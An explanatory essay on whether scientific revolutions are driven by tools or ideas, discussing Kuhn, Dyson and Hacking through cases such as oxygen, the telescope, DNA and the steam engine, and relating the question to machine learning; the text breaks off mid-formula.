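# Tool-driven and idea-driven scientific revolutions, and which kind machine learning has had

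## Kuhn's account of scientific revolutions and the terms of the question

Historians and philosophers of science usually use the term "scientific revolution" for an episode in which researchers in a field give up theories and standards they had worked by and adopt others. The standard examples are associated with Copernicus, Newton, Lavoisier and Einstein. Scholars have long disagreed about whether revolutions come mainly from new tools or from new ideas. Some changes begin with equipment, as when an astronomer builds a better telescope and finds uncharted objects. Others begin with a theory and need no new equipment. Ptolemy's followers counted the moon among the planets, while the followers of Copernicus saw the same moon and classed it as a satellite of the earth. Machine learning, the branch of computing in which a program acquires its behaviour from examples instead of hand-written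 rules, is a recent case in this dispute.

Much of the dispute goes back to Thomas Kuhn's *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962). Kuhn argued that science alternates between long periods of orderly work and upheavals that follow a pattern, rather than growing by steady accumulation. He had trained as a physicist before he turned to history, and he took nearly all his cases from physics, astronomy and chemistry. He returned repeatedly to the replacement of phlogiston by oxygen in the 1770s, which shows every step of the pattern.

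### Kuhn's cycle, from phlogiston to oxygen

The cycle starts from a *paradigm*. Kuhn used the word for achievements that a whole scientific community recognises and that for a time supply it with model problems and solutions. In his chapter *The Route to Normal Science*, he says such an achievement must be impressive enough to draw a lasting group of adherents away from rival approaches and open-ended enough to leave them plenty to do. His definition covers equipment as well as ideas, since a paradigm includes "law, theory, application, and instrumentation together". But Kuhn used the word inconsistently. In his introductory essay to the 2012 edition, the philosopher Ian Hacking recalls that Margaret Masterman found twenty-one senses of it in the book. The sense relevant to revolutions is the broad one, the shared achievements, theories and standards that guide a research community.

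Phlogiston theory played that role for chemists in the mid-eighteenth century. Phlogiston was a supposed ingredient of everything that burns. According to the theory, burning wood released phlogiston into the air, and a candle under a glass jar went out when the air around it could absorb no more. Roasting a metal until it crumbled drove off its phlogiston and left a powder, which chemists called a calx.

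Kuhn called research inside a paradigm *normal science*. Hacking, following Kuhn, divides it into measuring the facts that matter to the theory, reconciling stray observations with the theory, and working out what the theory implies. Kuhn called all of this puzzle-solving, because the researcher assumes that a solution exists. If the researcher doesn't find one, colleagues blame the researcher rather than the theory, as Kuhn writes in *The Response to Crisis*. The chemists who studied gases worked in this way. Almost all of them thought air was the only gas and attributed differences between samples to impurities, until Joseph Black showed in 1756 that "fixed air" (carbon dioxide) consistently differs from ordinary air. Henry Cavendish, Joseph Priestley and Carl Wilhelm Scheele then developed techniques for telling one gas from another. They all believed in phlogiston and often planned their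 experiments around it.

An *anomaly* is a result that violates the expectations a paradigm creates. In chemistry the important one concerned weight. Something that loses an ingredient should get lighter, yet some metals get heavier when roasted. A few Islamic chemists had known this centuries earlier, and several investigators in the seventeenth century had concluded that the metal takes something from the air. Most chemists saw no difficulty, because wood loses weight when it burns, as the theory required, and not everyone yet thought of weight as a measure of the quantity of matter. In his chapters on anomaly and crisis, Kuhn gives three reasons why this tolerance ended in the eighteenth century, two of which involve equipment. Chemists used the balance more and more as a standard instrument, new apparatus let them keep the gases that a reaction gave off, and Newton's theory of gravitation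 gradually persuaded them that more weight must mean more matter.

A *crisis* begins when an anomaly resists solution for so long that the field's ablest people turn to work on it. They propose conflicting repairs, and it becomes hard to say what the paradigm is. Some chemists suggested that phlogiston had negative weight, and others that particles of fire entered the metal as the phlogiston left. Kuhn reckons that by the early 1770s there were almost as many versions of the theory as there were chemists working on gases, yet none of those chemists suggested dropping it. He thought this was typical, because scientists abandon a paradigm only when they have another to replace it, even if facts count against it. He also acknowledged that many crises end without a revolution. Normal science may solve the problem, or researchers may leave it for a later generation with better tools.

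In chemistry a replacement did appear. Late in 1772 Antoine Lavoisier deposited a sealed note with the secretary of the French Academy. He was already convinced that something was wrong with phlogiston theory and that burning bodies absorb some part of the atmosphere, but he did not know which part. Scheele had isolated the gas, now called oxygen, but published too late to influence anyone. Priestley collected it in 1774 by heating the red oxide of mercury. According to the lecture slides *Chemical Revolution*, candles flared in it, charcoal glowed brighter, and recently asphyxiated mice revived. Priestley first identified it as nitrous oxide. In 1775 he decided it was "dephlogisticated air", common air with less than its usual share of phlogiston, which could therefore soak up more phlogiston from a flame. Lavoisier, possibly after a hint from Priestley, made the gas too and in 1775 reported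 that it was air in a purer state. By 1777 he had concluded that it was a distinct substance and one of the two main constituents of the atmosphere, a conclusion Priestley never accepted.

Kuhn calls it a *revolution* when a scientific community rejects a theory in favour of an incompatible one and also changes what it counts as a proper problem and a proper solution.

Kuhn's last term is *incommensurability*. As Hacking explains it, the new theory's claims cannot be strictly compared with the old theory's, because even the words they share have changed meaning. The two accounts of burning are an example.

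| What chemists observed | With phlogiston | With oxygen |
|---|---|---|
| Charcoal burns | It gives off phlogiston to the air | It combines with oxygen from the air |
| A candle in a sealed jar goes out | The air can absorb no more phlogiston | Too little oxygen is left |
| A metal turns to calx and gets heavier | The metal has lost phlogiston; the added weight needs a further assumption | The metal has taken up oxygen, which accounts for the weight |
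| A candle flares in Priestley's gas | The gas holds little phlogiston and has room for more | The gas is oxygen without the rest of the air |

The columns are not translations of each other. For Priestley, a calx was an elementary earth and the metal a compound of earth and phlogiston, while for Lavoisier the metal was the simple substance and the calx the compound. So the two men had no shared list of simple substances in which to state their disagreement. But both knew that calxes weigh more than metals, and both had to explain why. Kuhn wrote that choosing between paradigms involves comparing each with nature and with the other, and that the problems they can solve largely but never completely overlap.

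### Why readers concluded that ideas lead

Priestley collected oxygen before Lavoisier did and tested it on candles and mice, but he lacked the theory, which Lavoisier had in outline before he had the gas. Kuhn concludes that the discovery of oxygen did not by itself cause the change in chemistry, and that Lavoisier's earlier sense that something was wrong helped him recognise in Priestley's experiments a gas that Priestley could not recognise himself. If this is the general pattern, ideas come first and equipment produces what those ideas have prepared people to notice.

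The example rests on a philosophical claim called *theory-ladenness*, which holds that observations, and the instruments that yield them, already presuppose theory. In *Revolutions as Changes of World View*, Kuhn considers the objection that Priestley and Lavoisier observed the same thing and interpreted it differently. He argues that separating observation from interpretation would require a language that describes what is seen without borrowing from any theory. No attempt to construct such a language had yet succeeded, and those that came closest started from the terms of a current scientific theory or of everyday speech. Laboratory measurements are not neutral either, in his view, because researchers choose what to measure by the paradigm they hold. Still, he admits that without a developed alternative he cannot entirely give up the traditional view that experience is fixed and theories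 merely interpret it.

His best evidence is a routine laboratory test. To judge the "goodness" of a sample of air, chemists mixed two volumes of it with one volume of nitric oxide, shook the mixture over water and measured the gas left over. They knew from long experience that ordinary air left one volume and that any other gas, or polluted air, left more. Priestley and Lavoisier both ran the test on the new gas, got close to one volume and took the gas for a kind of air. Only much later, and partly by accident, did Priestley try other proportions. With four times as much nitric oxide, almost nothing was left over, which could never have happened with ordinary air. The standard recipe rested on a hidden assumption that no gas would behave as oxygen does. The tool itself was therefore theory-laden, and this delayed the discovery of oxygen.

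The discovery of Uranus is a less clear-cut case. On at least seventeen occasions between 1690 and 1781, astronomers recorded a star where Uranus must have been, and one of the best of them saw it on four successive nights without noticing that it moved. William Herschel, using a much improved telescope that he had built, noticed that the object had a visible disk, which is unusual for a star, and announced that it was a comet. Several months later, Anders Lexell suggested that it was a planet, after he had failed to fit a comet's orbit to its motion. Kuhn tells the story to show how the categories "star" and "comet" governed what astronomers saw. It does show that, but astronomers had misclassified Uranus for ninety years, and the correction began with a better telescope.

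Kuhn's account of chemistry has the same mixture. He traces the study of gases back to the air pump, and he says that the results that lead to novelty could not occur without special apparatus. His account is one-sided mostly because of what he left out. He concedes in his preface that, apart from brief asides, he has said nothing about the role of technological advance. Hacking writes that Kuhn, like the philosopher Karl Popper and many others before him, took the primary work of science to be theoretical and presented experiment as secondary. The historian of physics Schweber (2016), in *On Kuhnian and Hacking-Type Revolutions*, notes that other scholars faulted Kuhn for this emphasis. Among these critics, the physicist Freeman Dyson answered that new tools start revolutions more often than new concepts do. The historian Peter Galison answered that theory, experiment and instrument-making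 are partly independent traditions, and that none of them generally leads the others.

### Tools and ideas, roughly

Here, a *tool* is anything that extends what researchers can observe, measure, make or compute, such as the balance, the air pump or Herschel's telescope. An *idea* is a new concept, theory or principle, as distinct from the means of testing it. An example is Lavoisier's claim that things burn by combining with part of the air. Kuhn points out that discovery involves recognising both that something exists and what it is, so he would date the discovery of oxygen no more precisely than 1774 to 1777. Tools contribute more to the first kind of recognition, and ideas to the second.

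The line between ideas and tools is rough because some things start as one and become the other. The nitric oxide test began as an idea about how gases behave and became a procedure that chemists ran without thinking about it. Machine learning has many such cases, and classifying them requires a few technical terms.

A *neural network* is a mathematical function built from many simple units, usually arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable weights, adds the products, applies a simple fixed function to the sum and passes the result to the next layer. For example, the input might be a photograph encoded as numbers, and the output might be the probability that it shows a dog.

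The adjustable numbers are the network's *parameters*, and nobody sets them by hand. Small networks have a few thousand, and the largest have hundreds of billions or more.

*Training* sets them, generally by *gradient descent*. Researchers first choose a loss, a single number L that measures how far the network's outputs are from the desired ones. They then compute the gradient, which gives for each parameter the rate at which the loss changes as that parameter increases, and they move every parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

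new θ = old θ − η × (gradient of L at old θ)

where θ stands for the parameters and η for the step size. Take a toy network with one parameter w, a loss of (w − 3)² and a step size of 0.1. At w = 0 the gradient is −6, so w moves to 0.6; there the gradient is −4.8, so w moves to 1.08; and repeated steps bring it as close to 3 as one likes. Real training does the same thing with billions of parameters at once, and with a loss whose lowest point nobody knows in advance.

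*Compute* is the amount of arithmetic available for training models or running experiments. Researchers measure it in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication of two numbers. A network that uses each of its billion parameters once per input does one multiplication and one addition per parameter, or about two billion FLOP per pass, and training may take billions of passes.

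A *dataset* is a collection of examples to train or test on, such as photographs labeled with their contents. A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, so that groups can compare their methods on equal terms. An *algorithm* is a step-by-step procedure for computing something, such as gradient descent.

Compute, datasets, benchmarks and software count as tools, and the principle behind a new algorithm counts as an idea. But once an algorithm is in a software package that thousands of people run without reading the code, it is a tool for them, much as the nitric oxide test was for Priestley.

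### What depends on the answer

The two views lead to different forecasts of a field's next large change. If ideas lead, the change will come from someone who decides that a known result, which colleagues treat as a puzzle, refutes the accepted theory. Such a change needs little money but is hard to schedule. Habit, training, and a shortage of people willing to doubt a theory that still works would delay it, and more equipment would mostly yield more precise versions of what the field already believes. If tools lead, the change will come where engineers are about to bring an instrument to a new range, and its timing will depend on how costly or difficult the instrument is to build.

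The difference has practical consequences for machine learning. A shortage of computer chips would directly delay a tool-driven change, but would delay an idea-driven one only to the extent that people need chips to test the idea. Similarly, an AI research system that easily generates hypotheses should speed up a field that is short of good ones. In a field that already has more good hypotheses than it can test, the extra ones would have to wait, like the problems that Kuhn's scientists set aside until they have better tools.

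## Dyson's distinction between tool-driven and idea-driven revolutions

Freeman Dyson (1923–2020) was a theoretical physicist, but he thought tools start scientific revolutions more often than theories do. In a 1992 lecture, which Today in Science History quotes, he said great advances usually come from new tools rather than new doctrines. He developed the claim in *Imagined Worlds* (1997) and *The Sun, the Genome, and the Internet* (1999). He returned to the question in *Is Science Mostly Driven by Ideas or by Tools?* (2012), published in *Science* fifty years after Kuhn's book appeared.

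In *Imagined Worlds*, Dyson defines the two kinds of revolution by their effects. An idea-driven revolution (he writes "concept-driven") explains old things in new ways, while a tool-driven revolution leads people to discover "new things that have to be explained". He counts seven idea-driven revolutions in the last 500 years: quantum mechanics, which he took to be Kuhn's model, and six others named after Copernicus, Newton, Darwin, Maxwell, Freud and Einstein. He also counts about twenty tool-driven revolutions, which he thought impressed the public less but mattered just as much to science. His two main examples are Galileo's use of the telescope in astronomy and James Watson and Francis Crick's use of X-ray diffraction to find the structure of DNA.

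In his 1999 book, Dyson traces science to two older traditions that fused. Greek philosophy contributed the concepts, and the even older skilled crafts contributed the tools (quoted in Lewtan, 2012, *Freeman Dyson on Tool-Creation, Technology, and What Makes a Scientific Revolution*).

Dyson also had a philosophical motive. A reviewer in The Christian Century wrote that his quarrel with Kuhn's followers was about scientific realism, the view that there is an objective reality for scientists to describe. If astronomers change their minds because a new instrument reveals unexpected moons, the change is hard to attribute to fashion or rhetoric. But a realist can also hold that ideas come first, so the tally needs support from the cases themselves.

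### The telescope

Copernicus published his sun-centred system in 1543, and Galileo first turned a telescope on the sky in 1609, so the theory did not come from the instrument. Dyson could accept this, since he lists Copernicus separately among the idea-driven revolutions. He must mean that Galileo started a second revolution, and there is a good case for that under Dyson's definition. Within a few months Galileo saw mountains on the moon, four moons circling Jupiter, and many stars too faint for the naked eye. No theory had led astronomers to expect moons around Jupiter.

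Much of the importance of these observations, though, came from a theory that already existed. Late in 1610 Galileo found that Venus goes through a full set of phases, as the moon does. In Ptolemy's arrangement Venus always stays between the earth and the sun, so its lit side faces mostly away from us and it never looks nearly full. If Venus circles the sun, it sometimes passes behind the sun and does look nearly full. Astronomers therefore already had an explanation for what Galileo saw, and his observation counted against Ptolemy's. It did not prove Copernicus right, because Tycho Brahe had proposed in 1588 that the planets circle the sun while the sun circles the earth, and his system gives the same phases. Kepler's elliptical orbits, which made the new astronomy much more accurate, came from measurements Tycho had made with the naked eye.

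Not everyone who looked through a telescope saw what Galileo saw. *New Learning or Scientific Revolution?* describes a test of his telescope at which scholars agreed that it worked well on earth but denied that it showed four moons around Jupiter. One of them wrote, "On Earth it works wonders; in the heavens it deceives." Few people had any training in using a telescope, and fewer still in using one for astronomy. Kepler, who was sympathetic, spent the first nine days of September 1610 with his associate Benjamin Ursinus trying to verify the moons.

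The example therefore supports Dyson on the discovery of new objects, but not on the move from an earth-centred to a sun-centred universe, which was well under way before anyone had a telescope.

### X-ray diffraction and the structure of DNA

William and Lawrence Bragg, father and son, worked out how to locate atoms with X-rays shortly before the First World War. A crystal contains regular layers of atoms, and the X-rays that successive layers scatter reinforce each other only at certain angles:

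nλ = 2d sin θ

Here λ is the wavelength, d the distance between layers, θ the angle between the beam and the layers, and n a whole number. An experimenter who knows the wavelength and measures the angle can calculate the distance. For example, if the wavelength is 1.54 ångströms (ten-billionths of a metre), n is 1 and the angle is 13.1 degrees, the distance is 3.4 ångströms. This is the distance between neighbouring bases, the chemical units in DNA whose order carries genetic information.

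Some of the people who applied the method to DNA came from physics. *Microwaves, magnetism and machine grease* (Jogalekar, 2010) recounts that John Randall had worked on radar before he turned to biology and brought Maurice Wilkins and Rosalind Franklin to King's College London. Watson and Crick worked at Cambridge under Lawrence Bragg. In 1952 Franklin and her student Raymond Gosling took an unusually sharp picture of DNA, in which the spots form a cross.

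The cross in that picture indicates a helix, and the spacing of the spots shows that the helix repeats every 34 ångströms, or every ten bases. Franklin's data also gave the width of the molecule and helped to show that its backbone lies on the outside. But recognizing the helix required knowing what pattern a helix produces in X-rays. Crick was well prepared because he had just helped to derive that pattern. *Experience generalized* treats this recognition as a stage between looking at genetic material through a microscope and having a computer assemble a genome.

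The picture did not show where the atoms were, because film records the strength of each scattered beam but not its phase, the point the wave has reached in its cycle. Without the phases, nobody can calculate the structure directly. Watson and Crick instead built scale models from known bond lengths and angles. They also knew from Erwin Chargaff's chemical measurements that DNA contains about as much adenine as thymine, and about as much guanine as cytosine. The chemist Jerry Donohue told them that textbooks drew some of the bases in the wrong form. Using the corrected shapes, Watson found in February 1953 that an adenine–thymine pair has the same outline as a guanine–cytosine pair, so both fit inside a helix of constant width. The pairing also suggested how cells copy genes, since the order of bases on one strand determines the order on the other.

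Several failures help to separate what X-rays contributed from what ideas contributed. In 1951, before the sharp X-ray picture existed, Watson and Crick built a model with three strands and the backbone on the inside, and Franklin quickly saw that it was wrong. Linus Pauling, whose models of proteins had been very successful, proposed a similar structure early in 1953 from poorer X-ray data. Franklin had the best data and had worked out that there were two strands, but she had not found how the bases pair. Dyson is right that nobody would have solved the structure then without X-rays. But the base pairing, which changed biology most, came from chemistry and model-building.

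### Problems with the tally

The double helix also does not fit Dyson's definitions neatly. People had always known that children resemble their parents, and the structure helped to explain how. Dyson calls this episode tool-driven, yet it explained an old thing in a new way. Other episodes on his list also both explained old things and revealed new ones that needed explaining.

| Episode | Dyson's label | An old thing it explained | A new thing it led people to find |
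|---|---|---|---|
| Galileo's telescope | Tool-driven | The glow of the Milky Way, which comes from countless faint stars | The moons of Jupiter |
| Maxwell's theory of electromagnetism | Idea-driven | The nature of light | Radio waves, which Heinrich Hertz produced in the 1880s |
| Einstein's theory of gravitation | Idea-driven | A small drift in Mercury's orbit | The amount by which the sun bends starlight, which astronomers measured in 1919 |
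| The structure of DNA | Tool-driven | How genes can pass from parent to child | The pairing of bases |

With so much overlap, the label depends on which effect a historian considers more important, and Dyson offers no way to compare them.

Dyson also doesn't say how to count revolutions. He made the same argument in nearly the same words in a talk honouring the mathematical physicist George Green, and said there that he would not attempt a complete list of the tool-driven ones. A few examples aren't enough to check his figure of "about twenty". He may also have set a higher bar for ideas, since he counts only "major" idea-driven revolutions and names each after a famous person, and he leaves out Lavoisier, Kuhn's best-developed case.

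Dyson's ratio depends on which revolutions he lists. In Scientific American's *Chemistry and Biology* (2012), the chemist Ashutosh Jogalekar names four idea-driven revolutions in chemistry alone: the reform of the elements by Lavoisier and others, Friedrich Wöhler's synthesis of urea in 1828, Mendeleev's periodic table, and the application of quantum mechanics to the chemical bond. Even if the last is part of the quantum revolution that Dyson already counts, the other three raise his count of idea-driven revolutions from seven to ten. The ratio of tool-driven to idea-driven revolutions then falls from nearly three to one to two to one, without accounting for any omissions in geology or medicine.

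It is also unclear how closely a tool must be connected with a revolution to count as its driver. In 2012 Dyson pointed out that steam engines came before thermodynamics, the theory of heat and work. But Opinion Dominion (2022) quotes a review of the historian Bruce Hunt's work that makes a similar point about Maxwell, who developed his theory when telegraph wires already ran across the countryside. If coming first is enough, Maxwell should move to the tool-driven side of Dyson's list. Otherwise, the steam engine example needs a further argument, for instance that engineers' puzzles about efficiency gave Sadi Carnot his problem. Dyson's definitions don't require such an argument, because they cover only what a revolution did, not what caused it.

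### Whether Kuhn generalised from quantum mechanics

Dyson explained Kuhn's neglect of tools by saying, in the talk on Green, that Kuhn based his idea of a revolution on a single example, the arrival of quantum mechanics in the 1920s.

This is wrong as a description of *Structure*. Kuhn develops the cases of Copernicus and Lavoisier at length and mentions quantum mechanics mostly in passing. In his example of successive paradigms in optics, photons are only the latest stage, after Newton's particles and nineteenth-century waves. He also discusses a discovery that fits Dyson's definition of tool-driven science very well. In 1895 Wilhelm Röntgen was studying electrical discharges when a screen some distance away began to glow, and he traced the effect to X-rays, which physicists had not expected. According to his preface, Kuhn's project began with an experimental college course for non-scientists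 that introduced him to out-of-date science, rather than with quantum mechanics. Jogalekar tells the usual story that the decisive text was Aristotle's physics. By 2012 Dyson himself granted that Kuhn's book covers Copernicus, Galileo and Lavoisier.

Others have made better versions of the charge. In *Practice All the Way Down*, Galison connects Kuhn's habit of looking at science from theory downwards with his training in applied quantum theory. On this account, quantum physics influenced Kuhn's outlook but was not his only evidence. A commenter in Slate Star Codex's *Highlights From The Comments On Kuhn* (2019) objects that Kuhn keeps returning to a handful of atypical cases and that most sciences work quite differently from fundamental physics. The objection is fair even though the cases come from several centuries. Kuhn did think he could leave technology out. In his preface, as quoted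 in *Goethe Was Right*, he allows that outside conditions might affect when a crisis comes or which reforms are possible, but he did not expect them to "modify the main theses".

Kuhn discussed instruments more in a later essay, "Mathematical versus Experimental Traditions in the Development of Physical Science" (1976). He divided early modern physical science into two groups. The classical sciences, such as astronomy, mechanics and optics, dated from antiquity, and scholars rebuilt them in the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries. He called the other group, which included the study of electricity, magnetism, heat and chemistry, Baconian, after Francis Bacon, the English advocate of experiment. Baconian researchers used instruments to create conditions that would not otherwise occur in nature and collected the results, often without a theoretical goal. Kuhn noted that many of these instruments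 came from craft workshops, which also interested scholars. He thought the two groups remained distinct well into the nineteenth century.

Kuhn's division between classical and Baconian sciences is close to Dyson's history of philosophers and craftsmen, and in 2007 a reviewer in The New York Times placed Dyson on the Baconian side. But Kuhn called the Baconian sciences underdeveloped before the nineteenth century and thought they had added little to the understanding of nature in the seventeenth. He also held that the classical sciences changed with very little help from new instruments. Astronomy is a classical science, so he and Dyson disagree about the telescope. Kuhn's view fits Copernicus, who had no new instrument, but it fits Galileo badly, because he used the newly invented telescope to find Jupiter's moons.

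### Dyson's concessions and the case of chemistry

Dyson was less rigid than his tally suggests. In a 2003 review of Galison's book on Einstein and Henri Poincaré for The New York Review of Books, he called himself a "Galisonian" but wrote that the choice between ideas and tools is partly a matter of taste. He also sided with Kuhn on one case. In 1905, Poincaré and Einstein arrived at theories of fast-moving particles that made the same predictions. Both men knew the technology of electrical time signals well and had thought hard about space and time, but Poincaré kept the ether, the medium in which physicists thought light waves travelled, while Einstein discarded it. Dyson concluded that ideas were decisive, because the two men differed only in how receptive they were to new ones.

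That comparison explains why Einstein went further than Poincaré, but it can't show that clocks and telegraphs mattered little. Both men had these tools, so the tools would not explain why one went further, even if they helped both men a great deal.

The 2012 essay is more conciliatory still. In *Imagined Worlds* Dyson had accused Kuhn's book of misleading a generation of students and historians, but in the essay he wrote of Kuhn and Galison that "each of them depicts a partial view". An undated passage that Quotewise attributes to him likewise says both pictures are true but incomplete, because science needs new concepts as well as new tools. This view is more plausible than the earlier accusation, but it doesn't explain when concepts matter more than tools, or when tools matter more.

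In his reply to the 2012 essay, Jogalekar argues that tools matter more where the subject is too complicated for theory. He explains in Scientific American that theorists in quantum chemistry start with hydrogen and use a series of approximations to reach larger molecules, while chemists have determined the structures of millions of molecules with X-ray diffraction and with nuclear magnetic resonance, which uses the response of atomic nuclei to magnetic fields. He notes that predicting the most stable crystal of a simple molecule is far harder than growing it by trial and error. He expects the same pattern in areas of physics that deal with many interacting bodies, such as superconductivity. He also thinks tool-driven and idea-driven advances alternate, so that a field becomes ready for a general theory once it has gathered facts with new tools for long enough.

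In an example from biology, Dyson wrote that a theory of how proteins fold was still to come. In 2020 the AI program AlphaFold predicted the folded shapes of many proteins about as accurately as experiments could, but it had learned from structures that researchers had already measured. It gave biologists an excellent tool for finding structures, but they still lack the general theory Dyson had in mind.

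Dyson would have rejected the other half of Jogalekar's contrast, that physics is mainly idea-driven. In his talk on Green, he said that tool-driven revolutions predominate in physics too. Five of his seven idea-driven revolutions belong to physics and astronomy, but physics could have had even more tool-driven ones. Showing that chemistry depends more on tools than physics does would require counting both kinds of revolution in each field by the same rule, which neither Dyson nor Jogalekar does.

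## Hacking on experiment without theory and on revolutions that replace nothing

Dyson's examples show that instruments can come before theories, but he says little about what experimenters do with an instrument when they have no theory to test. The Canadian philosopher Ian Hacking (1936–2023) addressed this question in *Representing and Intervening* (1983), arguing that "experimentation has a life of its own". In a 1987 essay, he described a kind of revolution that does not fit Kuhn's pattern because it adds a new way of doing science and leaves the older ways in use.

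### What Hacking denied and what he granted

The chemist Justus von Liebig wrote in 1863 that an experiment without a theory, or at least an idea, behind it is to science what a child's rattle is to music. Hacking separates a weak and a strong version of this claim. He accepts the weak version, that experimenters need some ideas about nature and their apparatus before they start, because someone who tampered with things at random could not interpret the results. He rejects the strong version, that an experiment is worth doing only if it tests a theory about the phenomenon under study. In *Experimental Questions*, the physicist and historian Allan Franklin (1993) quotes Karl Popper as holding a view close to the strong version, that theory dominates experimental work from the first plans to the finishing touches.

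Hacking borrows an example from the chemist Humphry Davy, who held an inverted wine glass full of water over pond weed, collected the bubbles that rose, and found that a lit taper burned more brightly in the gas than in ordinary air. Davy had to know how to trap a gas and that a flame can help tell gases apart, as the weak claim requires. But he didn't need a theory of how plants make the gas, and the experiment was worth doing without one.

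Hacking thought that whether theory or experiment comes first differs from one science to another and from one period to another, and he agreed that theory prompts some excellent experiments. A few good counterexamples are enough to refute the strong claim that experiments always need a theory, but they can't show how often experimenters work without one, so his cases don't show whether Dyson's tally is right.

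### Four cases

In 1800 William Herschel was looking at the sun through coloured filters when he noticed that some let through a lot of heat and little light, while others did the reverse. He therefore spread sunlight into a spectrum with a prism and held a thermometer in each colour. In ten minutes it rose about 2 degrees Fahrenheit in the violet, just over 3 in the green and almost 7 in the red. It also rose beyond the red, where he could see no light. Herschel first supposed that this invisible heat was the same kind of thing as light. Then he measured how much heat and light various materials let through, found that the amounts didn't match, and decided that the two were different. Later physicists returned to his first view and now call the radiation infrared light. His finding survived both changes of theory, which makes it Hacking's clearest case of experiment without theory.

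In 1827 the botanist Robert Brown described how tiny particles from pollen jiggle constantly in water. Others had seen such motion before and taken it for a sign of life. Brown ruled that out by finding the same motion in powdered glass and stone. He was testing an idea, but not the one that eventually explained the motion. In 1905 Einstein calculated how far a particle should drift if water molecules keep striking it. The average squared distance grows in proportion to time, so a particle typically needs four times as long to drift twice as far. Jean Perrin confirmed this a few years later. Brown's observations were sound without the theory, but for nearly eighty years physicists could do little with them.

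Arno Penzias and Robert Wilson found the cosmic microwave background in 1964 and 1965 while working with a radio antenna in New Jersey. They picked up a faint hiss that came equally from every direction and remained after they had checked the equipment and cleaned out the pigeon droppings. It corresponded to radiation at about 3 degrees above absolute zero. Physicists at nearby Princeton were preparing to look for such radiation as a remnant of the Big Bang, but Penzias and Wilson did not know this when they made their measurements. According to Franklin, Hacking complains that a 1979 textbook tells the story as if radio astronomers had pointed a receiver at empty sky to check the theorists' prediction.

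Hacking is right about the order of events, but an earlier measurement shows how much the theory mattered. In 1941 the astronomer Andrew McKellar used the light absorbed by molecules in space to calculate that their temperature was about 2.3 degrees above absolute zero. The cosmic microwave background was keeping them at that temperature, but hardly anyone took an interest in the result. By 1965 physicists had a theory that made such a temperature important.

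Hacking's account of the steam engine supplies the causal link that Dyson's lacks. Thomas Newcomen built a working engine in 1712, James Watt added a separate condenser in the 1760s, and Richard Trevithick used high-pressure steam around 1800. Engineers compared engines by their "duty", the weight of water an engine could raise by one foot for each bushel of coal. Sadi Carnot asked in 1824 whether there was a limit to such improvements. In its later form his answer is

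maximum efficiency = 1 − (temperature of the condenser ÷ temperature of the steam)

with both temperatures measured from absolute zero. With steam at 100 °C (373 degrees above absolute zero) and a condenser at 30 °C (303 degrees), an engine can turn at most 19 per cent of the heat into work. With steam at 180 °C the limit is 33 per cent, which helps to explain why Trevithick's hotter steam was an improvement. Here the machines gave the theorist his problem. But Newcomen and Watt were trying to pump water, not to learn about heat, so the case supports Dyson's view of tools better than it supports Hacking's view of experiment.

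### Why people trust microscopes

Kuhn's point that observations presuppose theory seems to threaten all of this. If biologists need a theory of optics to interpret what they see through a microscope, then what they see is only as reliable as that theory. Hacking replies that people kept trusting microscopes when the theory changed. In the 1870s Ernst Abbe showed that diffraction, the spreading of light as it passes fine structures, is essential to how a microscope forms an image. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experiment in Physics* (1998) notes that biologists went on believing in the images despite this major change in the theory of the instrument.

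Hacking gives two reasons why microscopists were right to trust their microscopes. One is that they intervene in what they are looking at, by injecting fluid into a cell or staining it, and see the change they expected. The other is that microscopes that work by different physics show the same things. Hacking's example is the small dots, called dense bodies, that an electron microscope shows in blood platelets. To find out whether the instrument was producing the dots, researchers put the specimen on a tiny grid with labelled squares. They then looked at the same squares with a fluorescence microscope, which uses light, and found the dots in the same places.

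A simple calculation shows how strong this argument is. There are about 17 trillion ways to put ten dots in a hundred squares, with at most one per square. If every arrangement were equally likely, two unrelated defects would almost never produce the same one. But the calculation applies only if the defects are unrelated. From the 1950s on, many biologists saw folded membranes, which they called mesosomes, in electron microscope pictures of bacteria. Most later concluded that the chemicals used to prepare the specimens had produced the folds. Many laboratories had agreed, but they had all prepared their specimens in similar ways.

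Researchers also need theory to judge that two microscopes are different. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy grants this and still accepts Hacking's argument. That seems right, because the theory is about light and electrons, and biologists can rely on it without assuming anything about dense bodies.

The argument covers fewer cases than Hacking's general thesis, though. Franklin asks what happens when only one kind of instrument can detect something and nobody can intervene, as is common in astronomy. He lists other checks, such as testing the instrument on something already known or ruling out each plausible source of error. Sometimes the results themselves are the check. The moons that Galileo saw around Jupiter obey Kepler's rule for planets, that the cube of the orbit's size divided by the square of the period is constant. Europa's orbit is 1.59 times as wide as Io's and takes 2.01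 times as long, and 1.59 cubed and 2.01 squared are both about 4. Faulty lenses would be unlikely to produce spots that moved like that. This check requires a theory of orbits but no theory of how telescopes work.

### Phenomena that laboratories create

Hacking also thought that experimenters often create the phenomena they study. In 1879 Edwin Hall passed a current along a strip of gold leaf between the poles of a magnet and detected a small voltage across the strip. According to *We have never been ‘new experimentalists’*, Hacking used this effect and the later Josephson effect in superconductors to argue that "to experiment is to create, produce, refine and stabilize phenomena". He held that the effects did not exist until someone built the apparatus.

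Hall was following up a remark of Maxwell's that he doubted, and Josephson predicted his effect before anyone produced it, so neither example shows experiment preceding theory. They better support the claim that phenomena outlast theories. The Hall effect remained when its explanation changed. Hall found it eighteen years before J. J. Thomson identified the electron, which physicists now use to explain it.

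*Were experiments ever neglected?* (Simons and Vagelli, 2021) explains that Hacking used "create" in a modest sense, which doesn't imply that scientists decide what is true. The laser, for instance, may not have existed anywhere before people built one, but since then it has behaved as it does regardless of what anyone believes. Another of his examples, the maser, was a poor one. It amplifies microwaves as a laser amplifies light, but astronomers had found clouds of gas in space that do the same thing in 1965, so people had made only a controlled version.

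Hacking's best-known argument is that once physicists could spray electrons at a target to change something else, they had better reason to believe in electrons than any theory could give them. The electron, like the nitric oxide test, began as an idea and became a tool.

### Bachelard's objection and the history of the subject

The French philosopher Gaston Bachelard (1884–1962) had already made the case that equipment is theory in material form. His example was the mass spectroscope, which sorts atoms of the same element by weight. A magnet bends a beam of electrically charged atoms into a curve of radius

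r = mv / qB

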